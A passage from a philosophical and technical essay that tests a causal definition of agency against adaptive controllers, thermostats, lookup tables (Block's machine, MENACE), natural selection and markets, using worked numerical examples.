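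Some controllers do pass the formal test. Control theorists distinguish the controllers described so far from a second kind, which estimate how the process works and then calculate a suitable rule. Suppose the vat now returns to its target by itself at a rate of 1, and the designer wants to keep both the sensor's reading of the error and the effort spent correcting it small, giving equal weight to the square of each. Let s be the effect of one unit of output on the reading. It depends both on what the unit does to the vat and on the scale of the sensor. The standard formula for the best gain is

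gain = −(√(1 + s²) − 1) / s

The gain is −0.41 when s = 1 and +0.41 when s = −1, so the rule reverses when the unit does. If someone doubles the sensor's scale, s rises to 2 and the gain changes to −0.62. Nothing else depends on the reading, so this response meets the first condition. If someone unplugs the unit, s is zero whatever the sensor's scale and the best output is zero, so changing the scale doesn't change the rule, which meets the second condition. The controller therefore qualifies as an agent under the formal test, as long as it sends an occasional test pulse to keep its estimate of s up to date.

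It seems odd that this box passes the test while the rat fails. The box passes because it calculates what its output would achieve, which is also what Kenton and colleagues mean when they describe agents as choosing actions for reasons. But the calculation uses only one estimated number and one line of algebra.

Real controllers of this kind may do less well than the idealised one. Some calculate their gain by dividing by an estimate of b, and Brogliato mentions a method that adjusts the estimates to avoid dividing by zero. Berger and colleagues exclude the case where the input has no influence, saying it has "neither practical nor mathematical interest". A designer has little reason to care what a controller does after someone has unplugged it, but the formal test requires that case.

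### Philosophers on thermostats

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that even a thermostat has three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is about right. He thought a simple, well-understood machine was the best place to work out what it means to ascribe a belief, before ascribing beliefs to machines whose workings nobody fully knows. He did not think anyone needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, since its workings are easy to describe directly.

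Dennett also accepts that thermostats have beliefs, in an undemanding sense. He thinks a thermostat differs from a person greatly but only in degree, and that no sharp line separates things that really have beliefs from things that people merely describe as having them. The same device, attached to other equipment, could regulate something unrelated to heat, so little about the device itself determines that its beliefs are about temperature. As a system gains more senses and more ways of acting, fewer interpretations of its beliefs fit.

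Neither view requires a thermostat to cope with a rewired heater. Still, the rewiring shows how little we can predict in this case by attributing beliefs to the thermostat. Someone who treats it as believing that the room is cold and wanting it warm will correctly predict that it turns on a normal heater, but will wrongly predict that it turns off a heater that has begun to cool the room.

The philosopher Fred Dretske denied that thermostats are agents. A metal strip inside the thermostat bends as the temperature falls and closes a switch. An engineer connected the strip to the heater because its bending indicates the temperature. But what the strip indicates does not explain the thermostat's behaviour in the way a belief explains a person's, because any strip that bent at the same moments would also have closed the switch. Dretske argued that in an animal that learns, an internal state can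 come to control movement because of what it indicates, through the animal's own successes and failures. He therefore attributes the thermostat's apparent purpose to its designers, much as Kenton and colleagues do.

Self-adjusting controllers are a harder case for Dretske than thermostats. No engineer chose the homeostat's final settings. They stayed in place because of the results they had produced in the machine's own history, which at least resembles learning. But Ashby did choose the 45-degree limit that separated success from failure.

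López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object to accounts, including Ashby's, that identify agency with adaptive self-stabilisation. They argue that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep themselves in a stable state, but only the cell produces the standards by which it succeeds or fails. A thermostat's function comes from its user or designer. The same objection applies to the homeostat, the Nussbaum controller and the box that passes the formal test, because somebody else set their targets.

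But whether a system pursues a target doesn't seem to depend on where the target came from. An employee who keeps a vat at the temperature on a work order is still an agent, even though someone else chose the temperature. The employee also has other goals, which the controller lacks, but this doesn't show that the controller has no agency. It is only a reason to think the employee has more.

MacDermott and colleagues take this graded view. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, which has few options because it can choose only the heater's output. Three of them, Matt MacDermott, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, which does not count a thermostat without its designers as an agent. The two positions are compatible if the thermostat scores zero for adaptation but a little for its freedom to act and its influence on the room. However,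 MacDermott and colleagues also call adaptation the most important feature of agents, and a thermostat on its own has none. The homeostat ranks higher on adaptation because it could recover after Ashby reversed a connection.

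## Can a lookup table pass the test?

The self-adjusting controller that passes the formal test calculates what its output would achieve and then picks a rule. Someone could do these calculations in advance and write the results on a card. For the mouse, the card needs only four entries. The mouse should go right if p (the chance that it lands where it aims) and q (the chance that the cheese is on the right) are both high or both low, and left otherwise.

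A clockwork mouse could receive a signal indicating which of the four worlds it is in, then move according to this card. It would adapt exactly as the real mouse does, switching sides if the ice started to reverse its moves. It would therefore meet the one-sentence criterion, although nothing inside it compares one outcome with another.

The formal test involves setting p to 0.5, which the four-entry card doesn't cover. If the clockwork mouse treated 0.5 as "high", it would keep following the cheese and fail the second condition. A slightly bigger card solves this problem by adding a middle level for p and q, with "right" as the entry wherever the choice makes no difference.

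| | Cheese mostly on the right | Cheese equally often on each side | Cheese mostly on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse usually lands where it aims | right | right | left |
| Mouse lands at random | right | right | right |
| Mouse usually lands on the opposite side | left | right | right |

The entries in the middle row are all the same, so the policy stops responding to the cheese once the choice has no effect. The entries in the middle column are also all the same, so the link from the ice fails the first condition, as it did for the real mouse. As long as the experimenter uses only these nine worlds, the test cannot distinguish the two mice.

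The clockwork mouse could find out about the ice and the cheese for itself, as a real mouse does, if it kept two tallies. One would record how often the mouse had recently landed where it aimed, and the other how often the cheese had recently been on the right. The mouse would use both tallies to select the entry in its table.

Such tables quickly become unmanageable. A table for n parameters with k levels each needs kⁿ rows, so ten parameters at ten levels need ten billion. Filling them in at one row per second would take about 317 years. By contrast, the sign of (2p − 1)(2q − 1) gives the mouse's best move in every world on the card and every world between them.

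### Is the signal an input or a change of mechanism?

Whether the clockwork mouse changes its policy depends on how we describe the signal, even though the card and the movements are the same either way. If the signal is an input, like the sight of the cheese, the policy is the whole card, "find the right entry and make that move", and it never changes. If the signal instead sets the rule for the runs that follow, the policy is "go right" in some worlds and "go left" in others, so it does change.

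Since Kenton and colleagues count only lasting changes as mechanism interventions, a signal seems to be part of the mechanism if it is sent once before a long series of runs, but an input if it is sent in every run. It seems odd that an engineer could then turn an agent into a non-agent just by sending it the same message more often.

Always counting a description of the world as an input would exclude tables, but it would also exclude people, since they often learn of a change by being told about it, and what they are told is an input too. A well-informed person could be said to have one lifelong policy of doing whatever works best given what they have heard. In the discussion of the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Ryan Carey objected that physical systems do not come divided into variables and mechanisms. His objection applies even to a card with nine entries.

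### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers were discussing tables that imitate thinkers long before anyone proposed the adaptation criterion. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues against the view that intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason, is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types. He imagines programmers listing every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that starts with it and types the next line. It does the same after each further reply from the judge, picking from the conversations that match everything typed so far.

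This machine would have a sensible reply to anything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it produced a clever pun, that would be because a programmer had thought of it.

The judge could not expose the machine by asking different questions, because the list covers those too. Block concludes that two systems could behave alike, and would still behave alike if their stimuli were different, yet only one might be intelligent because of how it processes information. He would accept Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, and rules out only processing as elementary as this machine's.

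Block also extends the argument beyond typing. A Martian's eyes might work like film cameras, sending its brain grids of black and white dots. Only a finite number of sequences of grids can occur in a given time, so a large enough table could contain a response to every one.

The adaptation criterion is also about behaviour, so Block's argument applies to it too. If there are finitely many altered worlds, and the system can learn about them only through its senses or a signal, someone could in principle list all the right responses in advance. Testing more worlds would only require a longer table.

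But Block's conclusion is about thought, and an agent may not need to think. Some people would call a bacterium a simple agent without believing it reasons. The table is a problem for Kenton and colleagues mainly because they start from the idea that reasons move an agent's outputs. When the clockwork mouse goes left, it isn't because it expects to find cheese there. If the card had a misprint for one world, the mouse would keep walking away from the cheese in that world, and nothing in it would detect the mistake.

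### Tables that learn

Some lookup tables start without the answers. Around 1960 Donald Michie, a British researcher with little access to computers, built MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. It had 287 boxes, one for each essentially different position the opening player could face (Michie, *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, 1963). Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, counts 304 such positions, or 2,201 if rotations and reflections are counted separately.

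Each box contained coloured beads, with a colour for each possible move. The operator found the box for the current position, shook and tilted it, and played the move matching the bead that rolled to the front. Each colour started with four beads in the opening box, three in the boxes for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. After a win, the operator added three beads of the chosen colour to each box used in the game. After a draw he added one, and after a loss he removed the bead that had come out.

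The opening box, for example, started with four beads in each of three colours, so each opening had a 33% chance. After one game, the chance of repeating the same opening was 7/15 (47%) if the machine had won, 5/13 (38%) if it had drawn and 3/11 (27%) if it had lost.

Gardner (1962), in *How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play*, reports that Michie played 220 games against MENACE over two days in the first tournament. Michie won easily at first, but after 20 games the machine was drawing consistently. He then tried unsound moves to trap it, which worked until the machine learned to deal with them. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

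Brooks could not reproduce such fast progress in computer simulations, and suspects that Michie chose his moves to teach the machine. In Brooks's simulations, what MENACE learned over 4,000 games depended heavily on its opponent:

| Opponent in training | Wins, draws and losses against a random player | Wins, draws and losses against a perfect player |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59%, 13%, 28% | 0%, 24%, 76% |
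| Random player | 86%, 8%, 6% | 0%, 28%, 72% |
| Perfect player | 71%, 15%, 14% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

The machines started with the same beads and ended up with different policies because their moves had different results, as the one-sentence criterion requires. Nobody had put a list of good moves in the boxes. MENACE had no concept of three in a row, so one box learning to complete a diagonal did not help any other box do so. Brooks found that after 4,000 training games against a random player, MENACE did about as well against that opponent as a player who completed a row when possible, otherwise blocked the opponent's row, and otherwise moved at random.

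Although a card that never learns can pass the formal test, MENACE, which does learn, fails it for much the same reason as the homeostat. Suppose the operator ignores the board and declares every game a win. Whichever colours happen to come out early will multiply, and the opening box will come to favour some openings by chance. If he declares every game a draw, the same thing will happen, but usually to a lesser degree. The standard deviation of each opening's final share of the beads is about 21 percentage points with all wins and 13 with all draws. If he declares every game a loss, the opening box will be empty after 12 games. So the policy depends on the rule for scoring games even when the machine's moves have no effect on the score.

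Tabular reinforcement learning works similarly, but with numbers instead of beads. The mouse's table needs only two numbers, which estimate how often going right and going left lead to cheese. The program usually makes the move with the higher number, but sometimes tries the other to keep its estimate up to date. In the original world, the numbers settle near 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. If someone then starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the true chances swap and the numbers move towards their new values. Suppose each result moves the relevant number a tenth of the way towards 1 (cheese) or 0 (no cheese), and the program tries the less favoured move in one run out of ten. If results match their averages, the numbers will cross after about 18 runs. Two numbers are enough for any fixed values of p and q, including ones nobody anticipated.

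### Does the table borrow its adaptation?

One reply to the clockwork mouse is that the person who filled in the card did the adapting, much as Kenton and colleagues say of the thermostat's designers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, makes a similar argument about consciousness. A giant table that reproduced all of a person's responses would be an incredible coincidence unless something had selected it, so we should ask what did. Yudkowsky compares a table computed from a description of a human brain to a cellphone, which can produce speeches about consciousness because a conscious person is on the other end of the line.

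Block considers a similar comparison, with a two-way radio, but notes that the person on the other end of a radio hears the question, while the programmers finish their work before the judge types anything. This difference matters for adaptation. If an experimenter added a fourth square to the grid, someone steering a mouse by radio could take it into account, but the author of the card could do so only by foreseeing it.

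The argument from coincidence is also weak for small tables, because a good card could easily exist without anyone having worked it out. Someone who filled in the four-entry card by tossing a coin would get every move right one time in 16. For the nine-entry card, the chance of getting the best move in all four corners and one move repeated in the other five entries is 1 in 256.

Yudkowsky accepts that a table that matched a person by chance would not be conscious. Block thinks his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. If the same goes for agency, then an agent might have produced one of two identical cards and luck the other, and no experiment on the cards could tell them apart. The experimenter would have to find out whether the process that made each card would have made a different one in a different world. Anyone who gives this reply must therefore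 concede that the table's own behaviour in altered worlds is not enough to make it an agent.

It also has to explain why a real mouse's adaptation belongs to the mouse, since the mouse didn't make itself either. Block plausibly argues that if people build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its own, because they have not thought of its particular answers in advance. By the same standard, the card's adaptation is not its own, but MENACE's is, because Michie chose the rewards but did not put the winning moves in the boxes.

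### Does it matter that large tables cannot exist?

A table that could imitate a person would be impossibly large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Yudkowsky calculates that even twenty remarks of ten words each, using a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. So if a system copes with a wide enough variety of changes, we can be confident that it isn't just looking up the answers, which may be all an engineer needs to know.

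But Block argues that a claim about what intelligence is must hold for every logically possible machine, not only those someone could build. The same seems true of a definition of agency. Even if we consider only things someone could build, a card with nine entries is one of them.

One could add a size limit to the definition. Similarly, Dennett suggested to Block in 1978 that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without the amount of searching growing exponentially as the task gets longer. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it judges a system partly by how it works inside. He also thought the condition was unclear. A cleverly trimmed table might qualify if a system only has to postpone exponential growth until it completes the task, but humans might not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

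### Could we just call the table an agent?

Another option is to judge agency by behaviour and accept that the clockwork mouse is an agent. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, defends judging intelligence by behaviour but doesn't accept that Block's machine is intelligent. He argues that it lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

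A defender of the adaptation criterion could also look for a difference in behaviour. The clockwork mouse matches the real one in nine worlds, but if an experimenter put cheese in a new fourth square, only the real mouse would be likely to learn to go there. Real mice have limits too, since no mouse could learn about an effect that took a century to appear. This suggests that a system is an agent only with respect to some range of changes. The clockwork mouse would be an agent over nine worlds, a real mouse over many more, and a person over more still.

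This seems a reasonable way to talk, and it fits the concern about AI systems that competently pursue goals in conditions their designers did not foresee. A table filled in completely in advance can't do that, except by luck, while a table that learns might. The drawback is that agency no longer requires the system to act for reasons. The clockwork mouse would be an agent, though a very limited one, even if someone had filled in its card by tossing a coin.

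## Is natural selection an agent by this definition?

Natural selection makes a heritable trait more common when the individuals that have it leave more offspring. It can fit a population closely to its surroundings without foresight. Few people would call it an agent, yet it appears to pass both the formal test and the one-sentence version, which makes it a more serious counterexample than the sea cliff.

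### Beetles on sand and lava

A hypothetical population of beetles lives on pale sand, where birds easily spot the dark ones, so only one beetle in a hundred is dark. Then lava covers the sand and cools into black rock. Birds now spot the pale beetles more easily, and each dark beetle leaves 10% more offspring than each pale one. If offspring have the same colour as their parent, the ratio of dark to pale beetles grows by 10% each generation, and the dark share rises from 1% to 99% in about 96 generations.

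To apply the formal test, we can treat each beetle's life as one run. D is the beetle's colour, X is whether birds spot it, and U is its number of offspring. The mechanism for D, which serves as the policy, is the mix of colours in the population.

The mix of beetle colors responds to the mechanism for U, which is the rule linking being spotted to leaving offspring. If an experimenter reversed this rule by breeding only from the beetles that birds had spotted, pale beetles would spread on the lava. Nothing in the diagram depends on U, so the link between this mechanism and the mix of colors meets the first condition for a terminal edge.

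To test the second condition, the experimenter could use patchy ground where birds spot both colours equally often. Changing what happens to spotted beetles then affects both colours alike, so neither gains an advantage. The share of dark beetles changes only through drift, which occurs because some beetles happen to leave more offspring than others. In a population of 1,000 that is half dark, drift typically moves the dark share by about 1.6 percentage points per generation, in either direction. One colour eventually dies out, and the chance that dark survives equals its starting share, however birds treat the beetles they spot. The link therefore meets the second condition too, so by this test colour would count as a decision and offspring as a utility.

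This result depends on keeping the population the same size. If the new rule left every beetle without offspring, there would be no colours to measure. And if mutation kept bringing back the lost colour, the mix would vary more in a small population than in a large one. But an experimenter can hold the number of beetles constant, so these problems seem minor. The cliff fails the test because waves would reshape it even if its shape affected nothing, whereas selection changes the beetles' colour only because of colour's effects.

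### The reflex and the cactus

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the definition, accepts this result. In his reply to Ryan Carey, he wrote that a spinal reflex "reflects an agentic decision by evolution", and he said the same of an ant's decision to fight for its queen. He also suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which are agents in their own right rather than only inheriting their agency from whatever made them. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

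MacDermott, Everitt and colleagues place evolution at the bottom of a scale they take from Dennett. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. On this view, selection does adapt, but slowly. A species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat.

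Accepting selection as an agent also fits what Kenton and colleagues write about thermostats. If a thermostat gets its goal-directedness from its designers, a cactus presumably gets the purpose of its spines from selection. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second because the designers thought about what the heater would do, but that would add a condition to the adaptation criterion, which doesn't require thought.

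In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating the products of natural selection as agents (type 1) from treating selection itself as one (type 2). Wilson (2019), reviewing the book, illustrates type 1 with a cactus, which biologists can treat as if it had the goal of surviving and grew spines as a strategy. Okasha thinks type 1 is often justified, but that type 2 often causes confusion. According to a summary of his later paper *Concepts of Agency in Biology*, biologists use "as if" talk of agency mainly for organisms and sometimes for genes or groups, but not typically for the evolutionary process.

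Okasha's condition for type 1 is unity of purpose: an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. Conflict between genes can undermine this unity. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. These genes are inherited through seeds but not pollen, so stopping pollen production does not reduce their spread and may increase it if the plant makes more seeds. Stopping pollen production is therefore not a goal of the plant, though Okasha allows that we can treat it as a goal of those genes.

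Selection as a whole meets the same condition much less well than the plant does. It favours faster foxes and also faster rabbits, and it has no overall purpose that both serve. But this isn't decisive. Wilson argues that unity of purpose comes in degrees, and that we count people as agents despite a good deal of disunity.

Biologists and philosophers disagree about how useful it is to think in terms of agents. Gardner (2019), an evolutionary biologist, defends the practice because people are good at solving problems framed that way, including logical problems that otherwise stump them. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees with Okasha that type 2 thinking probably does more harm than good, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin defends it. This debate is mostly about which descriptions help scientists, so Okasha and Everitt could both be right. Selection might pass the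 test even if calling it an agent led biologists to expect the wrong things.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has called evolution an optimiser but not an agent, partly because it is spread out and has no clear boundary, whereas a single human brain solving the same problem is easier to separate from its environment. He also saw some sense in calling evolution a controller. If people try to wipe out a virus and it keeps mutating, evolution is in a way steering towards a world that still contains the virus. The lack of a boundary seems a weak reason to exclude selection, since MacDermott and colleagues count governments as agents, and governments don't have very clear boundaries either. A better reason would be that selection isn't steering towards any one thing.

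### When selection makes everyone worse off

The most obvious goal to attribute to natural selection is fitness, measured here by the average number of offspring. Whether selection raises this average depends on how individuals affect each other.

Suppose animals meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, and each animal's payoff is its number of offspring:

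- If both cooperate, each gets 3.
- If both defect, each gets 1.
- If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0.

Offspring behave as their parent did, and random deaths before breeding keep the population the same size. If a share x of the population cooperates and pairs form at random, then

cooperator's average = 3x

defector's average = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

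population's average = 1 + 3x − x²

Defectors always do better than cooperators, by 1 + x, so they spread. But the population's average falls as x falls.

| Generation | Share cooperating | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 4 | 93% | 2.92 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 12 | 3% | 1.09 |

This population still meets the one-sentence criterion, because its mix of behaviours depends on their effects. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 2 instead of 5, a population that started with 99% cooperators would end up with only cooperators. But if the population were an agent trying to maximise its average number of offspring, it would be doing about as badly as possible.

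The behaviour makes more sense if we treat each animal as the agent. Defecting is an animal's best response because it leads to more offspring whatever its partner does. This is type 1 thinking, and it supports Okasha's distinction because the goal that explains the result belongs to the animals, not to selection.

### What Fisher's theorem shows

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Many readers took it to mean that selection always raises average fitness, which the prisoner's dilemma shows to be false. In 1972 George Price worked out a reading on which the theorem is true. For organisms that copy a single parent, as here, it comes to

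increase due to selection = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

The variance measures how much fitness differs between individuals. It can't be negative, so the increase can't be negative either. But this increase is only the part of the change that comes from fitter types becoming more common while each type's fitness stays the same. The theorem leaves out changes in the environment, which includes the other animals.

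For example, when half the animals cooperate, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, so the population averages 2.25. The variance is 0.5625, and dividing it by 2.25 gives selection's direct effect, an increase of 0.25. In the next generation, only a third of the animals cooperate. If each type still had its old fitness, the average would be 2.5. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers the fitness of both types and reduces the average by 0.61, to 1.89.

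According to Veit, Gardner holds that the theorem "reveals the identity of the adaptive agent, the individual organism" and shows that the organism's agenda is to maximise its fitness. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Okasha concludes in his book that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, and that biologists have to defend such claims case by case with evidence. The example above supports Okasha, because the theorem holds in every generation even though average fitness falls by almost two thirds. Even if Gardner were right, the agent would be the organism, not selection.

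### When selection goes round in circles

Selection might have a goal other than raising average fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the share of defectors rises in every generation. But in some populations, no quantity that depends only on the mix of types can keep rising.

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males hold large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males look like females and sneak matings in the orange males' territories. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. So orange beats blue, yellow beats orange and blue beats yellow, as in rock-paper-scissors. In *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported that the most common colour changed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue over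 six years. That is only about one full cycle, so the field data alone can't show that the pattern keeps repeating. However, a model with values estimated from the field also predicted oscillations.

A simple model shows why cycles are a problem. Suppose males meet in pairs. The winner leaves 3 offspring, the loser leaves 1, and two males of the same colour leave 2 each. Let o, b and y be the shares of orange, blue and yellow. Then

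orange's fitness = 2 + b − y

blue's fitness = 2 + y − o

yellow's fitness = 2 + o − b

Every pair leaves four offspring in total, so average fitness is always 2. If the shares change smoothly, each share's proportional growth rate is its fitness minus the average. The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product o × b × y never changes, and the shares go round a closed loop forever. Selection therefore can't always be raising some quantity that depends only on the shares. Such a quantity would have to be higher at the end of each loop than at the start, but the shares are the same at both points.

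Cycles also make the formal test hard to apply, because Kenton and colleagues measure a policy after learning has settled, which never happens in this population. An experimenter could instead use long-run averages, which are one third for each colour in this model. Suppose orange then beats blue more decisively, so that the winner has 4 offspring and the loser has none. The averages become 50% yellow, 25% blue and 25% orange. The mix has changed in response to a change in the effects of throat colour, so the population still seems to meet the one-sentence criterion. But making orange more successful against blue has made orange rarer, and it's hard to say what goal this serves.

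Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026) reports a different argument for a similar conclusion, from a talk by the researcher Mani Hamidi. He argues that because grass and grasshoppers coexist in different niches, evolution neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. If evolution can't rank all outcomes, no single number can represent its goals. This argument seems weaker than the one from cycles. A gardener who grows both beans and roses may still be able to rank every possible garden, so coexistence doesn't show that a ranking is missing.

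### Selection under constant conditions

A defender of the definition can reply that selection does pursue a single quantity, average fitness, in simpler cases. If each type's fitness stays the same however common the types are, then nothing offsets the increase described by Fisher's theorem, and average fitness rises until only the fittest types remain. On the lava, if pale beetles leave one offspring each and dark beetles 1.1, the average rises from 1.001 when 1% are dark to 1.099 when 99% are. If wind covered the lava with sand again, average fitness would drop and then rise as pale beetles spread. So we can describe selection as pursuing the same goal on both lava and sand, and even someone who required agents to have a fixed utility might have to count it as an agent.

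This reply works for asexual organisms, and for sexual organisms when only one gene matters. With two or more genes it can fail even if the fitness of each combination of genes is constant, because sex breaks up good combinations. The mathematician Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that average fitness can then fall.

The reply can be extended by choosing a different quantity. The host of Hamidi's talk pointed out that a standard equation for selection can describe a population as moving ever closer to a stable mix, and Hamidi agreed that selection within a niche can work like this, as Sensorimotor AI reports. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stable mix is all defectors, so getting closer to it means having more defectors. But when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 2, a population that starts with 99% cooperators moves toward fewer defectors. The supposed goal therefore changes with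 the payoffs, unlike the mouse's goal of getting cheese, which stays the same however slippery the ice is.

So selection is a clear false positive when fitness depends on what other organisms do, and a debatable one when it doesn't. The first case is probably much more common, since rivals, predators and parasites make up a large part of most organisms' environment. The beetles may be an example too, because birds often learn to look for whichever kind of prey is common. If birds did this on the lava, dark beetles would lose some of their advantage as they became more common.

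## Are markets and voting groups agents by this definition?

Biologists can make sense of the prisoner's dilemma by treating each animal as an agent, even though selection as a whole has no goal there. A market as a whole may also have no goal, although its members really are agents. Buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones, but nobody needs to aim for the price at which they end up trading.

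### Adapting with nobody in charge

In *What's A "Market"?*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes two people who grow apples and bananas. With all her land, the first can grow 5 tons of apples or 1 ton of bananas. The second can grow 5 tons of apples or 20 tons of bananas. To grow one more ton of apples, the first must give up 0.2 tons of bananas, and the second must give up 4 tons. If the first grows one more ton of apples and the second one less, together they have as many apples as before and 3.8 more tons of bananas. They can keep gaining until their trade-off rates match or one of them grows only one crop.

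Suppose a new variety then lets the first grower produce 30 tons of bananas. She now gives up 6 tons of bananas for each extra ton of apples, while her neighbour gives up 4, so they do best to swap roles. In a market with thousands of growers, the same shift can happen without anyone planning it. The new variety makes bananas cheaper, so growers whose land suits it badly can earn more from apples, and they switch. The pattern of planting changes because planting has different effects, so the market meets the one-sentence criterion.

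A market can pass the formal test too. Let each season be one run, D the total amount of a crop that growers plant, and U their total income. If buyers start paying less, growers plant less. This link between what buyers pay and what growers plant meets the first condition because nothing in the diagram depends on income. It meets the second because growers would have no reason to respond to what buyers pay if a government guaranteed them the same income whatever they planted. The total amount planted therefore counts as one agent's decision. A diagram with separate variables for each farm would show many agents, each pursuing its own income.

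But the market is bad at pursuing its utility in the simpler diagram. Suppose each unit costs 20 to grow, and buyers will pay 100 − Q per unit when growers sell Q units. Competing growers plant more as long as the price is above 20, so Q ends up at 80 and nobody makes a profit. Someone who owned all the farms would grow 40 units, sell them at 60 and make a profit of 1,600.

A better candidate for the market's goal is the total gain from trade, which is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they cost to grow. This gain peaks at 3,200 when Q is 80, and is 2,400 when Q is 40. If the cost rises to 40, competition brings Q down to 60, which again maximizes the gain. So in this example the market does adapt toward something fixed. However, the example assumes that what people will pay for a crop doesn't depend on how rich they are.

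### Peppers and mushrooms

Wentworth has argued that markets generally have no utility function, because their behaviour depends on which participants own what. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, illustrated this claim with two people who trade peppers and mushrooms. The version below changes the numbers so that the market's total holdings stay fixed.

Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms:

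Alice's score = peppers² × mushrooms

Bob's score = peppers × mushrooms²

Together they own 90 peppers and 90 mushrooms, and they have already made every trade that would benefit both of them.

| | Alice is richer | Bob is richer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice owns | 80 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 30 peppers, 10 mushrooms |
| Bob owns | 10 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 80 mushrooms |
| Price of a mushroom | 2/3 of a pepper | 1.5 peppers |
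| Answer to an offer of one pepper for one mushroom | yes | no |

An outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom. When Alice is richer, accepting would raise her score from 384,000 to 387,099, so she accepts. When Bob is richer, accepting would lower his score from 384,000 to 380,701 and Alice's from 9,000 to 8,649, so both refuse. Either of them would make the opposite swap.

Someone who could see only the market's total holdings would think it preferred 91 peppers and 89 mushrooms to 90 of each in one case but not in the other. No utility function over those totals can predict both choices.

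A utility function that took account of who owns what could do better. Of all the ways to divide 90 peppers and 90 mushrooms, the division in the first column maximises

4 × log(Alice's score) + 1 × log(Bob's score)

and the division in the second column maximises the same sum with the weights swapped. The weights match the two people's wealth. At the first column's price, Alice's goods are worth 120 peppers and Bob's are worth 30. At the second column's price, hers are worth 45 and his are worth 180. The market serves them both, but it gives more weight to whoever is richer.

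If the ratio of people's wealth in this market never changed, we could treat the market as one agent with a fixed goal. But many of the changes that markets adapt to, such as a new crop variety, make some people richer and others poorer. The market's goal then changes along with its behaviour.

### How little the members' goals imply

The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, developed in the early 1970s, generalises this point. It concerns excess demand, the amount of a good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. If one person maximises a fixed utility function, their excess demand has to be consistent in many ways. For example, if they choose one basket of goods over another that they could also afford, they shouldn't choose the second when they could still afford the first.

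The theorem shows that almost none of this consistency has to survive when we add people's demands together. If there are at least as many people as goods, and no price is close to zero, almost any pattern of excess demand could come from a group of ordinary utility maximisers. The main restrictions left are that demand can't jump when prices change slightly, that only relative prices matter, and that the goods people want to buy are worth as much in total as the goods they want to sell. *Market Excess Demand Functions* (Sonnenschein, 1972) showed that, over some range of prices, the excess demand for one good can follow any polynomial. As the good's price goes up, excess demand could therefore fall, rise and fall again, reaching zero at several prices.

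Prices might not settle. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, mentions a 1960 result by the economist Herbert Scarf about economies that fail to reach equilibrium. In one simple case, three people each own one unit of a different good. The first wants equal amounts of goods 1 and 2, the second wants equal amounts of goods 2 and 3, and the third wants equal amounts of goods 3 and 1. If each price rises at a rate equal to the good's shortage and falls at a rate equal to its surplus, prices that start out of balance go round a closed loop. The product of the three prices never changes, like the product of the three colours' shares in the lizard model.

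The theorem shows what is possible when we can choose everyone's tastes and possessions freely, not what real markets usually do. Scarf's example also relies on a textbook process in which prices adjust before anyone trades, and Sunder notes that such auctions are rare. But the theorem means we can't infer that a market is an agent with a fixed utility just because all its traders are.

### A weaker kind of agent

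Wentworth once held that a market is a weaker kind of agent, one with incomplete preferences. For some pairs of options, it won't switch from either one to the other, yet it isn't indifferent between them, so it keeps whichever it has. This happens because every trader can refuse a trade that would make them worse off. That power to refuse also prevents an outsider from draining the market's resources through a cycle of trades. Wentworth thought this model described many real systems better than a single utility function does, and suggested that even a human mind might work like a committee whose members have vetoes.

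He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell credit Soares with the argument that members of such a group would gain by signing contracts that complete its preferences. Their example is a pizza that John and David have to share:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |
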